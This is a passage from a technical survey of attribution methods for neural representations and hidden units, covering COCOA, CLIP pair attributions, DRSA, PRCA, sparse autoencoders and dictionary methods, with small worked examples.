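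Removing only x2 lowers the cosine to 0.32 in both small networks. Removing only x1 lowers it to 0.95 in A and 0.71 in B, so x1 affects the direction of the hidden vector more in B than in A.

The scores are not complete, and a pixel that has no effect at all still gets a positive score, equal to the average cosine times the average mask value. Only differences between pixels carry information. Sampling adds noise to those differences. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. But their formula for the number of masks,

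$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

with error $t$ and failure probability $\delta$, requires about 26,500 masks for that accuracy. With 3,000 it guarantees an error below about 0.03.

RELAX also uses the spread of the cosines across masks to estimate how uncertain each score is. In a photograph with one bird in front and another in the background, RELAX gave the front bird high scores with low uncertainty for three widely used encoders, but its results for the other bird differed between encoders. *REPEAT* (2024) objects that this spread does not show whether a pixel is certainly important. It instead classifies each pixel as important or unimportant and measures the certainty of that classification.

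### Similarity to a corpus, minus similarity to a foil

Both of the previous targets compare the input only with itself. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that a user therefore cannot ask why a photograph resembles pictures of dogs. They add that a pixel can also score highly because removing it moves the vector in a meaningless direction, such as toward the vectors of noise.

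Their method, COCOA, lets the user choose two sets of examples. The corpus $C$ contains examples of whatever the user is asking about, and the foil $F$ contains examples to contrast it with. With $\cos(z, c)$ for the cosine between the hidden vectors of $z$ and $c$, the target is

$$g(z) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \cos(z, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \cos(z, f)$$

Lin and colleagues prove that this target equals the inner product of the vector, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction from the average foil to the average corpus example. A pixel that moves the scaled vector only at right angles to that direction does not affect the target, even if it changes the representation greatly in other ways.

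They compared four targets on three encoders, including a classifier of normal and abnormal bone X-rays and an encoder for CIFAR-10 trained without labels. The insertion test starts with a blurred image and restores its pixels in order of importance. At each step, a simple classifier that reads the hidden vector gives the probability of the corpus class, and the result is the area under that curve. Higher is better. The deletion test blurs the most important pixels first, and there lower is better. The scores below are for integrated gradients, on images that belong to the corpus class:

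| Target | X-ray insertion | X-ray deletion | CIFAR-10 insertion | CIFAR-10 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the image itself | .631 | .513 | .403 | .249 |
| The same, minus foil | .690 | .453 | .401 | .243 |
| Corpus only | .653 | .500 | .355 | .249 |
| Corpus minus foil (COCOA) | .807 | .330 | .386 | .230 |
| Random order | .624 | .629 | .329 | .329 |

On the X-rays, COCOA raised insertion from .631 to .807. Using the image's own vector as the target barely beat a random order on insertion, though it did beat random on deletion. Using the corpus or the foil alone helped little. On CIFAR-10, COCOA had the best deletion score but trailed on insertion, .386 to .403. With random masks instead of integrated gradients, it led on insertion too, .663 to .630, so the ranking of the targets depends partly on the attribution method.

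The comparison somewhat favours COCOA because the test measures the probability of the class that supplied the corpus, and the rival targets contain no information about which class that is. The advantage is clearest when the image belongs to a different class. On such X-rays, COCOA scored .647 on insertion, while the image's own vector scored .394, slightly below the random order's .406. These results show that COCOA works better for the question about the corpus, but they don't show that it describes the vector better in general.

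A corpus can also be text. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a photograph and its caption similar vectors. Lin and colleagues used the sentence "This is a photo of a P" as the corpus and put another object's name in the foil. For a photograph of a mountain under clouds, using "mountain" in the corpus and "clouds" in the foil highlighted the mountain, and swapping the two words highlighted the clouds. Explaining the image's cosine similarity to itself had scattered high and low scores over both. However, if the encoder has learned nothing about the corpus, COCOA cannot explain the resemblance, and the user cannot tell this from the heatmap.

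### Scores for pairs of features

With a caption as the corpus, the heatmap shows which image regions match the caption as a whole, but not which word matches which region. CLIP compares an image $x$ and a text $t$ by the inner product $s(x, t) = u(x)^\top v(t)$ of its two encoders' output vectors, so every term in the similarity multiplies a component of the image vector by a component of the text vector. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) therefore score each pair of an image feature and a text feature in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*.

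They choose a baseline for each input, a black image $x'$ and a text of padding tokens $t'$, and start from the part of the similarity that depends on both inputs together:

$$s(x, t) - s(x', t) - s(x, t') + s(x', t')$$

This difference of differences equals a double integral of the mixed second derivative of $s$, along one path from $x'$ to $x$ and another from $t'$ to $t$. Because neither encoder reads the other's input, the double integral splits into a product of two ordinary ones. Each is an integrated Jacobian. The Jacobian of an encoder is the table of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every input feature, and integrating it means averaging it along the straight line from the baseline, as integrated gradients does for a single output. The score of image feature $i$ with text feature $j$ is

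$$A_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\left(\sum_k J^{u}_{ki}\, J^{v}_{kj}\right)(t_j - t'_j)$$

The scores add up to the starting expression, apart from numerical error. They add up to the similarity only if the three terms that contain a baseline are close to zero. The derivation fails for models that mix the two inputs before comparing them.

Applied to two copies of the same input, the method breaks the label-free scores down further. For network B at (1, 3), with zero baselines, the table is:

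| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| x2 | −3 | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The totals are the label-free scores (2, 6). The table shows that x1 has a low score because its pairing with x2 cancels most of a contribution of 5. In network A, the off-diagonal entries are zero.

For real images and captions, the full table is too large to store, so Moeller and colleagues sum the entries for each image patch and token pair. A user can then select a phrase and see its heatmap, or select a region and see the words that match it. In CLIP models, they found fine-grained matches between phrases and objects, and negative scores for mismatches. The quality varied greatly between kinds of object and was lower on images unlike the training data.

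Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments*, used these scores to model where people look while they listen. In the experiment they reproduced, participants saw a boy, a cake and some toys. When participants heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake, the target object, before it was mentioned. "The boy will move" had no such effect. Shankar and colleagues computed the pair scores for the 18 original scenes with four CLIP models. For each scene, they added up the scores of the words so far and rescaled them to sum to one over the image. Before the target object was named, verbs like "eat" raised its lead over the other objects by 0.23 to 0.32, a significant effect in all four models. A baseline that used only the text encoder showed no significant effect.

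In people, the verb's advantage fades once the object has been named. The average advantage also shrank in the models, but the change was significant in only one of the four. Shankar and colleagues also set all negative scores, which they considered unreliable, to zero. The remaining scores rank regions by how well they match, but no longer add up to the similarity.

### Whether a number can stand for a vector

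All of these targets reduce the vector to a number before attribution begins. Even the table of pairs divides up a single similarity score. One can therefore fairly object that the heatmap explains the number rather than the vector.

The objection is correct, and it applies to any method that gives each feature only one score. In practice, the targets differ in how explicit the reduction is. Someone who explains coordinate 17, or the sum of all coordinates, has also reduced the vector to a number, usually without a reason for preferring that one. Writing the target down shows what the explanation ignores, which is rotations for the inner product, rotations and length for the cosine, and everything outside the chosen contrast for COCOA. Others can then dispute the choice, rerun the analysis with a different foil, or check whether a test measures the same thing as the target. Lin and colleagues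 found that COCOA was best at changing its own target, but they treated this as a sanity check and relied on the classifier's probabilities instead.

Stating the target does not remove the limits of the attribution method, and the impossibility theorem from the previous section also applies to these targets.

### Keeping the vector

The alternative is to give each input feature a vector of its own. Integrated gradients extends to this case by replacing the gradient with the Jacobian's column for feature $i$:

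$$c_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial h(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha, \qquad \sum_i c_i = h(x) - h(x')$$

In network A, x1 contributes (1, 0) and x2 contributes (0, 3). In network B, x1 contributes (2, −1) and x2 contributes (0, 3), which add up to the hidden vector (2, 2).

These vectors are enough to compute attributions for any target that is a weighted sum of the coordinates. The inner products of B's contributions with its hidden vector (2, 2) give the label-free scores, 2 and 6, and those with the output weights (1, 1) give the ordinary input map, 1 and 3. The user can therefore choose a target later and compare several without running the network again. But 10,000 pixels and 512 coordinates produce about five million numbers, and the coordinates are no easier to interpret than before.

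The calculation is simpler for an encoder that has only ReLUs and layers without constant terms. Its output is exactly its Jacobian times its input, $h(x) = J(x)\,x$, so each feature's contribution is its column of the Jacobian times its value. Glass Box UMAP's *Methodology* describes an encoder built to have this property. The encoder places similar data points near each other on a map, and each feature's contribution is a movement across the map. The documentation contrasts this exactness with the approximation error of other attribution methods. For such a ReLU network, though, integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives the same contributions, because the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input. Exactness here means that the contributions add up to the output, which doesn't show that zero is the right baseline.

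Transformers contain other nonlinear steps, so the equation does not hold for them as is. Golden makes it hold for language models, including Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B, by fixing certain nonlinear factors at their values for a given prompt. The output vector is then exactly the sum of each token's input vector multiplied by a matrix for that token. The fixed factors would change with a different prompt, so the matrices describe only how the model composed its output for this one.

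Another approach looks for input patterns that matter to the whole vector across many examples. In October 2026, Lintunen and Machado used it in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* to examine Wayfarer, an agent that learns to play video games. One of Wayfarer's networks turns the screen into six numbers that change slowly during play, and the agent sets itself goals of increasing or decreasing them. To find out what these numbers depend on, Lintunen and Machado applied a method that Jacob Hilton described in 2024.

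A small change $d$ in the pixels moves the hidden vector by about $Jd$, and the squared length of that movement is $d^\top J^\top J\, d$. Averaging $J^\top J$ over many screens gives a matrix $\Gamma$ that measures how sensitive the whole vector is to each pattern of pixel changes. A second matrix, the covariance $\Sigma$, measures how much the pixels actually vary together. The method then looks for a projection $P$ onto a few patterns that minimises

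$$\mathrm{Tr}\left((I - P)\,\Sigma\,(I - P)^\top\,\Gamma\right)$$

This is the variation that the patterns fail to capture, weighted by its effect on the representation. If $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix, the method becomes principal component analysis, the standard way to find the main patterns in data. The method needs many screens because the answer for a single screen is just the screen itself.

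No coordinate has a special role, and rotating the hidden space leaves $\Gamma$ unchanged. In network A, $\Gamma$ is the identity matrix. In B it is

$$\Gamma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so B's hidden vector is more sensitive to x1 than to x2, although the output is equally sensitive to both. The method has not escaped reduction entirely, since it measures each movement of the vector by its squared length, and a coordinate with a small range has little influence on the result. It also describes a set of inputs and gives no complete division for any one of them.

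In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the patterns highlighted keys, doors, skulls, laser gates and parts of the status display. Lintunen and Machado suggest that the representation tracks these objects because they mark the passages between parts of the game. They base this interpretation on looking at the maps. They have stronger support for a simpler finding in *Freeway*, where the player moves a character up and down across a road. They applied the method to one coordinate and found that it tracked two slow cars, which the player cannot control, when the network learned from the screen alone. When the network also had to predict the agent's own actions, the coordinate tracked the character's position. Across ten games, agents trained with that extra task performed better than those trained without it.

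## Choosing the units of the hidden layer

To explain an output in terms of a hidden layer, an analyst divides the output score among a set of hidden units. The layer's neurons are a ready-made set, but the analyst can also use other directions, groups of directions or SAE latents. Each choice of units gives different attributions for the same prediction.

### One layer, several divisions

Let $a$ be the vector of activations at the layer, and let $c$ contain the output's response to each activation, such as its gradient. Chormai and colleagues call $c$ the context vector. Neuron $j$ then scores $a_j c_j$. A direction $u$ of length 1 scores

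$$R_u = (u^\top a)(u^\top c)$$

which is how far the activations point along $u$, times how strongly the output responds to $u$.

In networks A and B the output is h1 + h2, so $c = (1, 1)$. At the input (1, 3), the hidden vector is (1, 3) in A and (2, 2) in B:

| Hidden units | Scores in A | Scores in B |
|---|---|---|
| The two neurons | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and its perpendicular | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

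The neurons' scores distinguish the two networks, but after a rotation of 45 degrees the scores are identical. The joint explanation no longer distinguishes the networks either, because in both of them x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 3 through the first direction, as in the ordinary input map.

This happens because $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ is the direction of the output weights. Whenever the output is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, the direction of those weights receives the whole score, leaving none for perpendicular directions. An analyst who finds a single direction responsible for a prediction may therefore have found only a copy of the output.

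The case for treating individual neurons as the natural units is stronger in layers with a ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it would change what the network computes. A transformer's residual stream has no step that acts on each coordinate separately, so the case for using its individual coordinates is weaker.

### Attribution through a virtual layer

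Most attribution methods score variables that the network computes, and a network does not compute its activation along an arbitrary direction as a separate variable. Chormai and colleagues solve this by inserting a virtual layer, which changes the coordinates and immediately changes them back. They take an orthogonal matrix $U$, whose columns have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, and cut it into blocks $U_1, \dots, U_K$. Each block defines a subspace, which serves as one hidden unit. The virtual layer computes $h_k = U_k^\top a$ for each block and adds the pieces back together:

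$$a' = \sum_k U_k h_k = \sum_k U_k U_k^\top a = a$$

The network's output stays exactly the same, but the $h_k$ are now variables that a method can score. The two-step scheme from the first section gives each subspace a score $R_k$ and then divides that score among the input features.

For gradient times input, the chain rule gives the first step. The derivative of the output with respect to $h_k$ is $U_k^\top c$, so

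$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

Integrated gradients and LRP lead to the same formula with a different context vector $c$. For integrated gradients from a zero baseline, $c$ is the gradient averaged along the path. For LRP, each entry of $c$ is a neuron's score divided by its activation. Shapley values do not fit the formula, so Chormai and colleagues compute them for the original channels and then use an LRP rule to pass them on to the subspaces.

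The scores of any orthogonal division add up to the same total:

$$\sum_k R_k = a^\top \Big(\sum_k U_k U_k^\top\Big) c = a^\top c$$

Completeness therefore gives no reason to prefer one orthogonal division over another.

For the second step, LRP repeats the backward pass and keeps only the relevance that flows through unit $k$. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, the linear approximation from the first section can hold $c$ at its value for the current input. An input feature that acts only by changing how strongly the output responds to a unit then gets no credit. Explaining $K$ units takes $K$ times as much computation as an ordinary heatmap.

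### Neurons and channels

Scoring neurons requires no extra data or training and covers the whole activation. In image networks, analysts usually score channels, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image. However, it is hard to know what a channel's score refers to.

Network Dissection is meant to name channels automatically. It compares the regions of an image where each channel is most active with outlines that people have drawn of objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A channel gets a concept's name if the overlap is more than 4% of their combined area. Chormai and colleagues ran it on VGG16, an image classifier. In a layer of 512 channels, the best matches covered 114 different concepts, but only 51 of these had a match that passed this lenient threshold. In a deeper layer, 96 of 144 concepts had one.

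Crabbé and van der Schaar tested whether units trained to have separate meanings also have heatmaps that are easy to tell apart. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Two variants, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, have a training penalty that pushes each number to track one property of the image, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 VAEs on handwritten digits and 120 on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes. They computed a heatmap for every hidden unit and correlated the heatmaps of units in the same network.

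Stronger disentanglement did not consistently make units attend to different pixels. As β rose, the similarity of the units' heatmaps fell only slightly on the digits (rank correlation −0.15) and increased on the shapes (0.43). Even in the networks whose units had the least similar heatmaps, several units highlighted the same part of an image. One unit highlighted the interior of a square in one picture and only its edges in a similar picture.

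Crabbé and van der Schaar explain that different properties can depend on the same pixels. The edges of a square reveal both its position and its size, so the attributions for a position unit and a size unit should both highlight the edges. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the highlighted pixels whether the two units represent different properties. Changing one property at a time and recording which unit responds would be a better test.

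### Directions for labelled concepts

An analyst who already has a concept in mind can look for its direction instead of finding a direction and naming it afterwards. TCAV, the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), needs only examples of the concept, and the network does not have to be trained with the concept as a label. To find "striped", the analyst runs striped and random images through the network up to the chosen layer, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

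TCAV then computes the directional derivative $v^\top \nabla_a y$ for each photograph of a class, such as zebras. A positive value means moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive value.

This measures sensitivity, not contribution, much as an investment's rate of return differs from the money it earned. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) adds that the score uses only the sign of each derivative, so "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Visual-TCAV instead computes integrated gradients at the hidden layer and keeps the positive attributions. It then weights each channel by how closely it matches the concept, and counts only the regions of the image where the concept appears. This gives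 the size of each concept's contribution in each photograph, using as few as 30 example images per concept.

These sizes do not add up to the prediction because concepts can overlap. De Santis and colleagues give the example of "car" and "wheel", which overlap in meaning and in the image. In Network A, suppose one concept lies along (1, 0) and another along $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Scored separately, they get 1 and 4, which add up to 5, more than the output of 4.

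Chormai and colleagues remove the double counting by replacing one of the two factors in the formula. If the concept directions are the columns of $U$ and $u_k^+$ is row $k$ of its pseudo-inverse, the score becomes

$$R_k = (u_k^\top a)(u_k^+ c)$$

The two concepts now get 0 and 4, which add up correctly. But the first concept's score fell from 1 to 0 only because the second was on the list. When concepts overlap, scores generally cannot both add up and be independent of the other concepts chosen.

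Labelled directions also omit whatever nobody thought to label. An unsuspected watermark has no example set and receives no score of its own.

### Clusters and factors

Unsupervised methods look for structure in the activations themselves. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) argue that one direction is often too narrow to represent a concept such as "shirt", which can take many forms. They collect activation vectors from many positions in many photographs and write each vector as a combination of a few of the others. They then cluster the vectors that appear in each other's combinations and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find a small set of directions that spans each cluster.

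For VGG16's "basketball" class, the method found recognisable groups for shirts, heads, the ball and the gym's floor and walls. Single PCA directions gave more scattered regions, split colourful shirts among several concepts and missed the ball. This comparison was made by looking at example images, so it supports using wider units but does not measure how much better they are. In the main experiments, Vielhaben and colleagues score a concept by adding up the pixel attributions in the region where it appears, so anything else the network detects there also contributes to the score.

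Other methods factorise the activations. Non-negative matrix factorisation writes each activation vector as a sum of a few patterns in non-negative amounts, so the patterns can add but not cancel. The concept methods CRAFT and ICE use it to find the patterns that best reconstruct the activations, but these may not preserve the information that the rest of the network uses.

In *FACE*, Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2025) took images that a classifier labelled correctly, replaced the activations with each method's reconstruction, and ran the rest of the network to measure the loss of accuracy. With CRAFT's patterns, accuracy on the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. A small reconstruction error can have a large effect if it lies in a direction to which the output is sensitive.

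Their remedy adds a penalty for changing the predictions. With $\hat{A}$ for the reconstructed activations, and $p$ and $\hat{p}$ for the class probabilities before and after reconstruction, FACE minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|A - \hat{A}\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat{p})$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. On ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the results for one classifier were:

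| Method | Reconstruction error | Change in predictions (KL) |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | .296 | .359 |
| CRAFT | .451 | .240 |
| FACE | .497 | .220 |

The method with the best reconstruction changed the predictions most. FACE also ranked concepts differently from CRAFT. For photographs of rabbits, FACE's most important concept was the fur on the body, while CRAFT's was the head.

A set of units must preserve the network's predictions, but this is a weak test. In networks A and B, the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ alone preserves the output perfectly but shows nothing about how the hidden layer works. FACE operates on the last hidden layer, where every class has such a direction. Its reconstruction term discourages using only these directions, because a few copies of the class scores would reconstruct the activations badly. Even so, better agreement with the predictions does not by itself show that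 the patterns are steps in the network's calculation.

### Subspaces chosen for relevance

PCA selects the directions in which the activations vary most, and a network may ignore those directions or count them against a class. Principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), from Chormai and colleagues, uses the context vector as well. It looks for the $d$ directions with the highest average score:

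$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I_d$$

The average runs over a set of examples, such as photographs of one class. The solution consists of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[a c^\top + c a^\top\right]$$

An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The average score along each eigenvector is half its eigenvalue. If $c$ equals $a$, PRCA becomes PCA without the usual subtraction of the mean.

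For network A at the single input (1, 3), the calculation is short:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 4 & 6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\lambda}{2} = 2 \pm \sqrt{5}$$

The two directions score about 4.24 and −0.24. In network B they score 4 and 0, so PRCA distinguishes the networks, though less clearly than the neurons do.

The negative score of −0.24 arises because PRCA found a direction that scores more than the whole output, so the remaining direction's score must offset the excess. It isn't separate evidence against the output, since both of A's neurons contribute positively. The first PRCA direction can also score more than the whole in large networks. On VGG16, its average score was 13.63 with LRP, compared with 11.47 for the whole layer, and 44.69 with Shapley values, compared with 17.22. An analyst should therefore not report such a score as a percentage of the prediction.

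PRCA also depends on the scale of each neuron. If we double B's first hidden unit and halve its output weight, the output and the neurons' scores of 2 and 2 stay the same, but the PRCA scores change from 4 and 0 to 4.5 and −0.5.

PRCA separates what supports a class from the rest. To separate several kinds of support from each other, Chormai and colleagues developed disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), the method behind the "basketball" example in the first section. It divides the whole layer into a chosen number of subspaces and computes each subspace's score on each example, with negative scores set to zero. Its objective combines these scores in two stages:

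- Across examples, it takes an average that gives extra weight to the highest scores. A subspace does well if it is very relevant to some examples, even if it is irrelevant to others.
- Across subspaces, it takes an average that gives extra weight to the lowest results. This prevents one subspace from taking all the relevance.

No formula gives the best division directly, so the algorithm starts from a random orthogonal matrix and alternates between improving the objective and making the matrix orthogonal again. Chormai and colleagues ran it from three starting points for each class and kept the best result. With 10,000 activation vectors per class, this took about ten minutes for a layer of 512 channels.

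They tested both methods by patch-flipping, a version of the deletion test from the previous section. It removes whole patches of the image, fills the gaps from the surrounding pixels and tracks the class score. Lower is again better. For four subspaces, the test removes the top patches of all four heatmaps in parallel. The results for VGG16 with LRP, averaged over 50 classes, were:

| How the units were chosen | One dimension | Four subspaces |
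|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, undivided | 5.97 | 5.97 |
| At random | 9.28 | 4.07 |
| From the existing channels | 7.67 | 3.36 |
| From the activations alone | 7.92 (PCA) | 3.20 |
| From activations and context vectors | 5.36 (PRCA) | 2.81 (DRSA) |

PRCA did much better than PCA, and its single direction even outperformed the whole layer. Chormai and colleagues suggest that the projection removes negative signals that had hidden mildly relevant parts of the image. With four subspaces, even a random division improved on the undivided heatmap, so its score of 4.07 is the fair baseline. Fitting the subspaces to the activations accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the score to 3.20, and adding the context vector lowered it further to 2.81. On a newer classifier, NFNet-F0, the context vector made no difference.

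The four-subspace test gives higher scores to units that highlight different parts of an image. The β-VAE experiment showed that units for a shape's position and its size can depend on the same edges, so these units would score badly however well they matched the network's calculation.

A practical case also supports DRSA. Some ImageNet photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and VGG16 uses it as evidence for "carton". One of four DRSA subspaces captured the watermark without any labels. Its score separated watermarked photographs from others with an AUROC of 0.909, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Chormai and colleagues then added watermarks to a quarter of the test photographs of other objects. Subtracting that subspace's excess score from the carton score raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer raised it by 4.8 points but required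 photographs with artificial watermarks.

### SAE latents

An orthogonal division cannot have more units than the layer has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes this limit because the set of directions it learns, called the dictionary, can be much larger.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard form. An encoder turns the activation vector $a$ into a longer vector $f$, and a decoder rebuilds $a$ from it:

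$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry $f_k$ is the activation of one SAE latent, and the matching column $d_k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. The SAE is trained to reconstruct its input accurately while keeping $f$ sparse, with most entries equal to zero.

The selection rule $\sigma$ and the training penalty determine which latents stay active. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) names three common designs. The oldest uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of all latent activations. This pushes small activations to zero but also shrinks large ones. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and discards the rest. JumpReLU leaves an activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

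The reconstruction is never exact, so an explanation has to include an error term $e = a - \hat{a}$. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* adds this error back at each layer and holds it fixed, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The score of a layer then splits into three parts:

$$a^\top c = \sum_k f_k\, d_k^\top c \;+\; b_{\text{dec}}^\top c \;+\; e^\top c$$

The sum contains the scores of the latents and a final, unnamed term, which is the score of whatever the dictionary does not capture.

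The size of the reconstruction error is a poor guide to its attribution score. Suppose an SAE reconstructs network A's hidden vector (1, 3) from a single latent with activation 3 along (0.6, 0.8). The reconstruction is (1.8, 2.4) and the error is (−0.8, 0.6), which accounts for 10% of the vector's squared length. With output weights of (1, 1), the latent scores 4.2 and the error scores −0.2. If the weights were (−4, 3) instead, the output would be 5 and the error would score 5, while the latent would score 0 despite capturing 90% of the squared length.

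In language models the unexplained part is often large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer it examined and 53% at layer 22. A good overall figure can also mislead. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance in activations. But a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of that variance, and the SAEs reconstruct it almost perfectly. If $w_1$ is that direction's share, the unexplained fraction in the remaining directions is roughly

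$$\frac{\text{unexplained fraction overall}}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen this is 33%, about 890 times the overall figure. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents left 12% to 33% of this remaining variance unexplained, but still did better than PCA with 64 components.

A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can also describe the same vector in several ways. With the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), network A's hidden vector is 1 times the first plus 3 times the second. It is also 5/3 times the second plus 5/3 times the third. Both descriptions reproduce the vector without error, but the first gives scores of 1 and 3, while the second gives about 1.67 and 2.33. Which description an SAE uses depends on its training and not on the network it describes, so separately trained SAEs can give different scores.

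The number of units is also a problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared each prompt with an altered version and found that between 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example had a nonzero score. An analyst can read only the latents with the largest scores, so the readable explanation omits many small scores as well as the error term.

### Dictionaries built without the model

In October 2026, Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, moved the dictionary from the hidden layer to the input. Their method, DictXAI, writes the input $x$ as a sparse sum of known patterns $d_j$, called atoms, and adds one atom for the residual:

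$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j + d_0, \qquad y = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j d_j + d_0\Big)$$

Here $f$ is the network. Like an SAE's error term, the residual atom $d_0$ keeps the prediction exact. Ordinary attribution methods then divide the output among the atoms. DictXAI has no encoder and finds the coefficients $\alpha_j$ separately for each input.

The atoms can come from a formula, from laboratory measurements or from training on example inputs. Schnake and colleagues used a formula to study a network that classifies the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, as narrow or prolonged. An ordinary heatmap highlighted the spikes in both classes. DictXAI used 300,000 waveforms of known shape and width, and its scores suggested that the network detects wide complexes and outputs "narrow" by default when it finds none. If so, noise that obscures the wide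 complexes should shift the output toward "narrow". Moderate noise did so, although extreme noise reversed the effect. In practice, a noisy recording could therefore make a prolonged complex look normal.

The same dictionary works for any network that takes the same kind of input, so an analyst can compare two architectures directly. But DictXAI does not explain a hidden layer. Integrated gradients gives each atom the same score for network A as for network B, just as it does for each input.

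### Units that are easy to name and units that the network uses

The options differ in what they require, what they leave out and how an analyst finds out what a unit means:

| Hidden units | What they require | What the scores leave out | Where the names come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, channels | Only the network | Nothing | Inspecting examples, often with mixed results |
| Labelled directions | Example images for each concept | Everything nobody labelled | The analyst, in advance |
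| Clusters, factors | Unlabelled activations | Whatever the reconstruction misses | Inspecting image regions |
| PRCA, DRSA | Activations and context vectors | Nothing, if the remainder is included | Inspecting heatmaps |
| SAE latents | Many activations and a second network | The error term | Inspecting examples for thousands of latents |
| Input dictionaries (for comparison) | A list of patterns, or data to learn them from | The residual and the hidden layer | The patterns themselves, if known in advance |

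Several of these experiments show that units people can name easily tend to fit the network less closely. Schnake and colleagues compared two dictionaries for handwritten digits. One consisted of about 10,000 Gabor filters, which are small striped patches with a known position, width and angle. The other consisted of 800 atoms learned from the digits, which have no such description. The Gabor dictionary had almost twice the reconstruction error, despite being much larger.

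In the patch-flipping test with Shapley values, the channel groups that Network Dissection named after human concepts scored 3.30 on VGG16, worse than random subspaces at 2.96. The comparison is uneven because each random subspace covered a quarter of the layer, while a named group had only four or five channels on average. It still shows that a unit with a convincing name can contribute little to the prediction.

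There is much less evidence on readability than on fit. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user study, and researchers named DRSA's subspaces by looking at heatmaps. A DRSA subspace in the VGG16 experiments had 128 dimensions, so a label such as "outfits" may cover several things that the network treats differently.

The choice of units should depend on the analyst's goal. An analyst who wants to know whether a classifier relies on a known feature should fit a direction for it, because this fixes the unit's name before any score is computed. Finding an unsuspected shortcut requires units that nobody chose in advance, such as DRSA subspaces or SAE latents, and the analyst should then report the score of the error term or remainder next to the scores of the named units. If that score is as large as the ones being interpreted, the dictionary has missed too much of the prediction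 to support the explanation.

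## Scoring hidden units by their effect on the output

An analyst who has divided a layer into hidden units still has to measure how much each unit affects the output. The direct method is to change one unit at a time and rerun the network. This takes at least one run per unit, so most methods estimate the result from gradients, but some of those estimates are badly wrong.

Below, $F(h)$ is the output score as a function of the hidden units $h$, and $h'$ contains their baseline values. For language models, $F$ is usually the difference between the scores of two possible answers.

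### Changing one unit at a time

The exact effect of unit $k$ is the drop in the output when the unit takes its baseline value:

$$R_k = F(h) - F(h \text{ with } h_k \text{ replaced by } h'_k)$$

A positive score means that the unit supports the output. Ablation sets $h'_k$ to zero or to the unit's average value, while patching sets it to the unit's value on a second input. For the sentence about Mary and John in the second section, the second input might swap the two names.

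*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument for patching, that it gives a unit only values the network really produces. Setting the unit to zero may give it a value it never otherwise has. But the choice of second prompt affects what the scores measure. If that prompt replaces one of the names with a random one, the scores show how the model prefers the right name to a random name, not how it chooses between Mary and John.

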